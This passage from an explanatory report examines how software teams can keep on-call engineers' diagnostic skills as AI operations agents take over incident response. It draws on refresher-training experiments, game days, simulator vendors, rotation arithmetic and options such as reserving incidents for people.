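| Actions rejected | None | Restarting the database | None; the pair undid the release |

These two engineers can diagnose a failure by themselves, though slowly. When the agent gave them an answer, they looked only at the evidence it cited until the fix had failed. They resemble the nurses who followed a misleading prediction about patients they could have judged unaided, and more rounds without the agent might not help. They may do better by writing down a rival explanation before they approve anything. A pair that never found the slow address service would need practice in diagnosis itself.

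One morning isn't enough to judge an engineer, because one of the faults may have been harder than the others. The organisers would need several sessions, with the conditions swapped between faults. At the end of each session, the pairs should explain their first guesses and hear what the cause was. Volz's students, who got no feedback, lost skill despite regular practice.

### Experiments on refresher training

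The best controlled evidence on refreshers comes from simulated industrial plants, the setting Bainbridge wrote about. In *Counteracting skill decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) ran two experiments, each with 68 people who had learned to start up a simulated plant. In one, some participants refreshed their skill by practising the procedure and others by demonstrating it. Both methods helped people retain the skill, but demonstrating it involved a higher mental workload. In the other, some participants rehearsed the procedure without operating the plant and others took a test of their knowledge of it. Both groups retained their knowledge but lost a moderate amount of skill, which a knowledge test alone would not have detected.

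Four years later, the same two psychologists published a larger comparison, *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018). They gave 240 engineering students two hours of training in starting up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour, and the rest had none. The refresher was either four practice start-ups with the manual, one start-up as a test, or written exercises such as putting the steps in order. The following week, all the students started up the plant without help.

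The students learned one of three versions of the task. In the fixed version they always followed the same 13 steps. In the conditional version they then had to read two temperatures and choose the steps that matched. In the parallel version they ran two sequences at once. The researchers counted mistakes as a share of all the mistakes a student could have made:

| Refresher | Fixed | Conditional | Parallel |
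|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in every version. Across all three versions, refreshers reliably reduced mistakes, and practice reliably beat the test. But in the conditional version, the three refreshers together were not reliably better than none on the main task. Even the students who had practised that task produced only 106 litres of purified gas on average, compared with 378 in their best attempt during training. Those who had done written exercises produced less than one litre.

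The conditional version is the closest of the three to on-call work, because what to do next depends on the state of the system. Its weak result therefore suggests that half an hour of revision may not be enough. The task is still far from diagnosis, since the students chose between two branches they had already learned. They were also beginners, and the gaps in practice lasted weeks, not months. Frank and Kluge acknowledged both limits.

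The written exercises are only limited evidence against the Wheel of Misfortune, which also doesn't involve operating a system. Its players choose what to examine and learn what they would have seen, whereas the students mostly recalled steps. The results still suggest that talking through a failure is a poor substitute for practising on a working system, especially for mitigation.

Stress can also affect what people remember to do. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), some students gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 in front of an unfriendly panel before they started the plant. They produced about as much as the others but were worse at a side task, reporting a tank's level every 50 seconds. An engineer under pressure from managers might similarly complete a fix and miss a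 second problem. Students who had no refresher did significantly worse overall.

According to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), a review of research in high-risk industries found that even modest refreshers, such as watching a video, can help bring a skill back to mind. Less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises than from going over the material mentally. *What should I do now?* describes a virtual-reality refresher for 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry, who then made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. These were test scenarios, and some of the improvement may have come from the trainees getting used to the simulator.

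It is unclear how often to repeat an exercise. Some studies of medical simulators found that people kept their skills for 14 months, others found that performance had fallen after six months, and *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports no consensus. *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay* found a loss after two months. In groups that retrained at that interval, the average practical score fell from 16.3 to 14.8 between one refresher and the next, while the average knowledge test score rose. Resuscitation is partly physical, so a software team can't base its schedule on these figures.

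All of these experiments covered skills that trainers could specify in advance, mostly set procedures. None tested whether refreshers help people find a cause they had not been taught, which is the ability on-call engineers are most likely to need when an agent fails.

### Have game days improved real incidents?

No published study appears to have measured whether teams that run game days or use incident simulators handle later real incidents better than teams that don't. Such a study would be difficult because recovery times vary so much that an average can hide a real improvement, as Davidovič's simulations showed.

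Companies that run game days report improvements. Google once repeated tests that had caused serious failures two or three years earlier, and its teams resolved them easily. The number of people who could find the emergency plan also grew from one to more than 100. But Google measured these gains in exercises, after repairing many of the faults that earlier exercises had exposed, so they don't show how much its engineers had improved. In slides from November 2023, Google says it runs DiRT partly to build "muscle memory" that shortens the time to mitigate real incidents, but it gives no measurement of that effect.

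A speaker in Datadog's *Another Journey of Chaos Engineering (Stitch Fix)* described a team at Twilio that held a game day every sprint and then launched the company's largest system to date. Traffic grew fiftyfold in two weeks, and the speaker reported "zero issues". This is a testimonial with no comparison group. The game days may well explain the smooth launch, because the team used them to decide which weaknesses to fix. But if nothing went wrong, the launch isn't evidence that the engineers had become better at diagnosis.

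### The market for incident simulators

Several companies now use the problem of lost practice to promote their products. Uptime Labs, which makes simulated incidents for training, discussed the problem with Chime and the incident-management software company Rootly. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, the participants made largely the same argument as Bainbridge, which they called the Leftover Principle, and concluded that companies may need to invest more in game days, simulations and similar exercises.

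The argument is reasonable, but it comes partly from a company that sells the remedy, and InfoQ reports no measurements of whether simulators work. InfoQ also notes that the US standards agency NIST raised related concerns in 2026, including a lack of research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. Those concerns support the description of the problem more than they support any product.

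PagerDuty, whose software alerts on-call engineers, also sells an AI operations agent. In *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, a post on the company's blog, Bird (2026) repeats Bainbridge's warning about lost practice and proposes a "flight simulator for incident response", in which teams rehearse against their own incident history. He says that PagerDuty's incident reviews and the agent's memory of past cases are the beginning of one. PagerDuty would then be selling a replacement for the practice that its own agent takes away.

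Bird admits that "we don't yet have anything as good as a flight simulator to train on", and that practising for an incident nobody has seen is much harder than practising for a known engine failure. He describes a searchable record from which somebody could build exercises. Airline simulators, by contrast, reproduce the cockpit closely enough for regulators to accept simulated landings as recent experience.

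Before buying a simulator, a team could ask whether it copies the team's own services or those of an invented company. Practice on an invented company's services may teach good diagnostic habits, but it can't keep an engineer's mental model of her own systems up to date. The team could also ask the seller for results from a trial in which engineers with and without the training faced a failure that neither group had seen. Without such results, customer satisfaction is mainly evidence that people liked the sessions.

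### Where staged failures fall short

People in an exercise know that something is about to break. Google tells its teams the week or month of an exercise three or four months ahead, and the organisers mark the alerts as tests so that nobody neglects a real fault. These precautions are sensible, but they remove much of the surprise, and engineers don't have to decide whether the alarm is real. Engineers also know that a cause exists and that a colleague expects them to find it. If they have heard that the agent may be wrong that morning, they will question it more than they would on an ordinary night, so the results probably overstate how well they would do then.

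The scenarios are also limited to failures that someone has already seen or imagined. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Rehearsing familiar faults gave the 747 pilots no advantage with new ones, and Amazon's DynamoDB team had assumed in its drills that a recovery tool would work. Organisers can make an exercise less predictable by basing it on another company's failure, such as the AWS outage, while also breaking one of the team's own tools.

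Exercises also go out of date. A scenario based on an incident from two years ago may teach engineers about a service their team has since replaced and leave them more confident in the wrong mental model. Bird points out that every improvement in an agent's abilities changes how things fail, so practicing on its mistakes from the spring may prepare engineers poorly for the autumn. Somebody has to keep rewriting the scenarios, and a busy team will be tempted to reuse last year's.

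Most people at an exercise don't get to lead it. If a team of eight runs a Wheel of Misfortune every week with two players, each member plays about 13 times a year. In a large annual exercise, a few people may make most of the decisions. Watching probably has some value, since the review that Ruhr University Bochum summarised found that observation can refresh a skill, but junior engineers need the hands-on turns most. Organisers can follow DiRT's example and keep senior engineers out of some rounds. Otherwise the same confident people may lead every time, partly because the exercise goes faster when they do.

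Google has probably done more of these exercises than almost any other company, but it advises in its 2016 chapter that no number of hypothetical disasters will fully prepare an engineer for going on call, and that people always learn more from real outages.

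## On-call rotations that keep engineers diagnosing

Engineers handle real outages when they are on call, so the size of the rotation affects how much they learn. Google's *Being On-Call*, another chapter of the 2016 book, warns that teams can have too little of this work, which it calls "operational underload". Engineers who are out of touch with running systems for long periods may become overconfident or underconfident, and they discover gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. Google therefore recommends keeping teams small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter.

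Google also says its engineers should spend no more than a quarter of their time on call. With week-long shifts and two people on duty, a primary and a secondary, a single site therefore needs at least eight engineers. With the same shifts, a team of more than 26 would be too large to give everyone a week on call each quarter.

Frequent on-call turns build skill partly because engineers learn to recognise failures. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) notes that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before identifies it from the symptoms and checks the likely cause at once, while a newcomer must work from first principles. Palcuie spent his first three months at Anthropic on call for the systems that serve Claude, apparently alone. He called this a fast and very effective way to learn, but really stressful.

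Repetition can also teach bad habits. Google's chapter describes an alert that fires for the fourth time in a week, after an outside system caused the first three. The engineer is tempted to blame the same system without investigating. Engineers therefore need some variety in their incidents as well as enough of them.

### Counting diagnoses instead of shifts

Google's rule is based on the number of shifts, which made sense when engineers had some work to do on most shifts. According to Great Circle (2018), Google's engineers typically received a single-digit number of alerts a week, or slightly more. An AI agent can take over most of that work without changing the schedule.

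Suppose a team of eight has 480 incidents a year, and one engineer is on call each week. Each engineer takes six or seven shifts a year and diagnoses 60 incidents. If the team adopts an agent that resolves 90% of incidents, engineers are on call as often as before, so the team still meets Google's recommendation, but each engineer diagnoses only six incidents a year.

That is less than one incident per shift. If incidents arrive at random, about two shifts in five will have none, and an engineer has more than a one in five chance of getting no incidents to diagnose in a given quarter.

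The team could reserve a tenth of the agent's 432 incidents for people, which adds 5.4 a year for each engineer. It could also hold a monthly exercise and take turns leading it, which adds 1.5. The table shows each engineer's yearly total, and what it would be if the team halved its rotation.

| Practice per engineer per year | Eight engineers | Four engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents before the agent | 60 | 120 |
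| Incidents the agent can't resolve | 6 | 12 |
| Reserved incidents | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Exercises led | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total with the agent | 12.9 | 25.8 |

These totals are useful for comparing schedules, but they can't show whether an engineer gets enough practice. No study of on-call engineers gives a minimum amount, and the rows aren't equivalent. The six incidents the agent can't resolve will be harder than the 60 that came before. Engineers may also have less context, as InfoQ reports, because they join after the agent has done much of the investigation. One such incident might teach an experienced engineer more than ten routine ones, but teach a beginner very little.

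US federal regulations (eCFR) also require a licensed reactor operator to perform an operator's functions on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Reactor operators work throughout a shift, but an on-call engineer may sleep through one, so a software team would need to count something other than shifts.

Under the reactor rules that Gan and Gan (2026) describe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an operator who misses the minimum must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All operators take a yearly operating test and practise specified abnormal events. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch, not on hours.

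An organisation also has to record the practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit which found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, three years after encouraging them to do so. A software team could log each incident in which an engineer named a cause before seeing the agent's answer, along with the type of failure.

### Ways to keep engineers diagnosing

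Researchers and consultants have proposed several ways to give on-call engineers practice diagnosing incidents, but no software team appears to have published results from trying them. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

The simplest way to keep engineers diagnosing is to schedule shifts without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. On these shifts, an engineer has to decide whether each alert is real, find the evidence and choose a mitigation, without knowing whether the problem is easy. The team also finds out whether it could cope if the agent failed. Great Circle advises companies to treat AI tools as useful but not required, and suggests that engineers also do some software releases by hand at low-risk times.

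If the team of eight switched the agent off for one week in ten, each engineer would be on call without it only about once every 18 months. Switching it off more often for shorter periods would give each engineer the same total practice with shorter gaps.

Alternating may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists still worked without AI on some days but may have lost skill anyway, and Volz's students who alternated did not clearly retain more than those who always used the tablet.

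Reserving incidents for people is a more flexible method, because the team can choose which ones. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind make a more general version of this proposal. They suggest that a system which allocates work should perhaps give people some tasks it would otherwise have given to AI, purely to maintain their skills. They accept that this is slightly inefficient. Three months later, Google's reliability engineers called preserving manual skills counterproductive.

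Tomašev and colleagues also propose a system that would track what each junior can do and assign work just beyond it. An AI agent would help at first, for example with templates, and then withdraw that help as the junior improved. They prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work. For on-call engineers, the agent might initially list the logs worth opening, and later provide only the alert. But a team can't know how hard an incident is before somebody has diagnosed it, so the agent would have to diagnose it first and withhold the answer. Its estimate of the difficulty would be least reliable for unfamiliar failures. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the idea.

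Teams can also have engineers write down their own hypothesis before they read the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to a consultancy report cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026). The agent can start work on the alert as usual, but its diagnosis stays hidden until the engineer has typed a suspected cause and an observation that would rule it out.

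Writing a hypothesis before seeing the agent's diagnosis takes a minute or two and gives engineers many more attempts than reserving incidents for them does. If half of the agent's 432 fixes needed approval, each of the eight engineers would write 27 hypotheses a year, compared with 5.4 reserved incidents. Each attempt gives less practice, though, because the engineer makes only a first guess and then compares it with an answer that may itself be wrong. Tired engineers may also type "bad release" every time, and nobody would notice because that guess would often be right.

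A less drastic option is to limit the agent to collecting evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an assistant that follows human-written procedures and gathers information for operators. Its main strength is speed, since a human operator could do everything it does. Engineers still have to interpret the evidence, but get less practice deciding which evidence to look for.

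### Sharing out the practice

A team that reserves 43 incidents a year for engineers also has to decide who diagnoses them. If two juniors took them all, each would diagnose about 22, and the six senior engineers would have only their share of the incidents the agent couldn't resolve.

Singh and colleagues examined a similar choice in an economic model, in which a company decides how far to involve each worker in tasks that AI does better. If workers can't leave, the company involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn and it costs least to bring them to a useful level. If workers can easily move to another employer, the company may involve the more skilled most, because it competes for staff by offering work that builds their skills, and more skilled workers value this most. The model uses no data from real companies, but it shows that a manager trying to keep good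 staff and a manager preparing for the agent's next failure might assign the same incidents differently.

Pairing a junior with a veteran avoids part of this conflict, because both work on the same incident. The junior could lead while the veteran stays quiet unless users are at risk. A team that already has a primary and a secondary on call could do this during the day without adding anyone to the rotation, but at night it would mean waking two people instead of one.

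### Slower recovery, and which incidents to reserve

Reserving incidents for engineers makes users wait longer for a fix. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a paper on agents that repair networks, reports that the agents resolved well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster than people had. If an agent takes 30 seconds and an engineer takes 50 minutes, reserving 43 incidents a year would add about 36 hours of incident time. According to Google's chapter, a service that promises 99.99% availability can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. One reserved incident that stopped such a service for 50 minutes would use up almost a year's allowance.

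Reserving only low-severity incidents for engineers limits the harm if fixes take longer, but many of these incidents are familiar faults with known fixes. PagerDuty's *How AI Agents Are Redefining the SRE Role* (2025) recommends that agents handle such recurring incidents alone, that people approve the agent's fix when a problem is partly understood, and that people lead only on novel or complex ones. A team that takes back some of the recurring incidents may mainly practise looking up the answer. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026), which models how workers lose skill when they delegate to AI, assumes rather than shows that easy repeated tasks are less likely to build skill than tasks suited to training. The assumption is plausible, since an engineer learns little from restarting the same stuck program for the tenth time.

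Severity measures harm to users, not how hard the cause is to find. A memory leak in an internal reporting tool might bother three people and take a day to explain. The best incidents to reserve for engineers do little harm and have an unfamiliar cause. The team can't know the cause in advance, but it can exclude alerts that match an existing runbook.

Engineers who handle only low-severity incidents, even well-chosen ones, rarely have to stop a self-sustaining overload, coordinate five teams or decide whether a risky mitigation is worth it. Exercises would have to cover these skills.

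The team could include more serious incidents in two ways without making users wait very long. It could give the engineer a ten-minute head start before the agent takes over. Across 43 incidents a year, that would add at most about seven hours of trouble, but some engineers would stop before they found the cause. Or the agent could mitigate the incident at once and hide its explanation, and the engineer would work out the cause the next morning from saved data. The engineer would get no practice at mitigation, and the agent's fix would give away part of the answer. The fix might also destroy evidence, since restarting a program clears its memory. The table compares these options, but its entries are judgements because nobody has measured them.

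| What the team reserves | Cost to users | What engineers practise least |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | High, since some incidents will be serious | Unfamiliar failures, if most are repeats |
| Low-severity incidents | Low | Pressure, coordination and risky decisions |
| A ten-minute head start | Moderate | Slow, difficult diagnoses |
| Diagnosis after the agent's fix | Almost none | Triage and mitigation |

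### Night work

Google's chapter says that night shifts harm people's health, and that splitting a team between two sites in different time zones is better because nobody has to work at night. Palcuie works under this arrangement. London hands over to the US West Coast at 6 p.m., and the earliest he has to start is 6 a.m.

But a second site also gives each engineer less practice. Google recommends at least six engineers at each site, and if twelve people share the 48 incidents the agent can't resolve, each gets four a year instead of six.

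The team can reserve incidents that arrive during working hours, so nobody has to be woken for them. A 40-hour week is just under a quarter of all hours, so if incidents arrive evenly, about 103 of the agent's 432 will fall in working time, more than twice as many as the team wants to reserve. Engineers who practise only in the daytime won't get used to diagnosing at three in the morning, but they will still have to handle some of the agent's failures at night.

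### Resistance from engineers and managers

Engineers have reasons to dislike rotations that make them diagnose incidents the agent could have fixed. A senior colleague once told Palcuie that people don't get promoted for fixing incidents, and he agrees that this is true after the first few years. Companies reward engineers for preventing whole classes of failure, and diagnosing individual incidents takes time from that work. Mitchell and colleagues also report early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. Some engineers may use AI anyway, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. A team could monitor for this, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance.

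*Oncall* (O'Connor, 2022) makes the strongest case against treating on-call work as valuable. O'Connor, who led reliability teams at Google and then Twilio, calls it a necessary "waste of time" that companies should minimise and spread evenly across all qualified engineers. He argues that leaving it to an elite group makes a company more willing to tolerate complicated systems. He also thinks teams use incident response to justify their size, so a manager who reserves incidents for people rather than AI agents might appear to be protecting jobs.

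O'Connor wrote before AI operations agents became common and did not discuss skill fade, which his advice would make worse. If 40 engineers shared the 48 remaining incidents, each would diagnose about one a year. But he has a point about complexity, since a system that fewer people need to understand is probably easier to take over as well as cheaper to run.

Managers have less reason to give engineers practice as the agent improves. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that chooses how much routine work its staff should do for practice while an automated checker looks for errors. It left all of that work to staff when it had the weakest of three checkers, and none when it had the strongest. While the checker worked, the organisation caught 99.3% of errors with the strongest checker and 86.8% with the weakest. When the checker first failed, the organisation that had the strongest one caught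 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation that had the weakest.

The managers in this model foresaw the loss of skill and still found it cheaper to accept, partly because the organisation could start retraining at once and recovered most of the difference within ten periods. Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors without its checker added no cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. These results depend on values that Gan and Gan chose, and the modelled work was checking, not incident response. Still, a manager with an excellent agent faces much the same decision, and an incident in which the agent fails may be over before any retraining takes effect.

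For the hypothetical team, the extra work from reserving a tenth of the agent's incidents for engineers looks modest. Google's chapter estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including the review and the permanent fix. At that rate, the agent saves each of the eight engineers about 324 hours a year, and the reserved incidents would take up about 32 of them. That is probably an overestimate, because somebody may still have to make the permanent fix when an agent stops the immediate harm.

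Staff turnover could rise or fall as a result. PagerDuty, which sells AI agents, says that engineers are more likely to stay if they have less repetitive work. Singh and colleagues assume that people also value jobs that build skills they can use elsewhere. An engineer might be glad to stop handling repetitive alerts but still leave because she is no longer learning.

### Burnout in small rotations

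Halving the number of engineers in the rotation gives them the most practice but disrupts their personal lives the most. If four engineers covered both primary and secondary, each would be on call every other week, twice as often as Google's limit allows.

Google has also used pay to limit on-call work. In 2018, according to Great Circle, it paid engineers 33% of their normal rate for time on call outside working hours if they had to respond within 30 minutes, and 66% if they had to respond within five. It capped this pay at 15% of salary to prevent burnout, and managers needed a vice-president's approval to exceed the cap. With a 40-hour week and one person on call at a time, eight engineers on the 30-minute rate would each earn about 13% of their salary in on-call pay, while four would each earn about 26%, which is over the cap. Eight engineers on the five-minute rate would also exceed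 it.

An agent makes a small rotation less exhausting by reducing the number of incidents engineers handle. With 48 incidents left over and 43 reserved, the engineer on call would handle fewer than two a week, whereas Google's limit is two in a 12-hour shift. But the engineer still has to stay near a laptop and answer the phone. Palcuie, who considers himself lucky in his schedule, says being on call is "never quite relaxing". And if one person leaves a rotation of four, the others are on call every third week.

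A team can schedule diagnostic practice separately from on-call coverage. All eight engineers could share the nights and weekends, while during working hours the incidents reserved for human diagnosis go to whoever has diagnosed the fewest lately. A log of unaided diagnoses would identify that engineer, who might well be the most senior.
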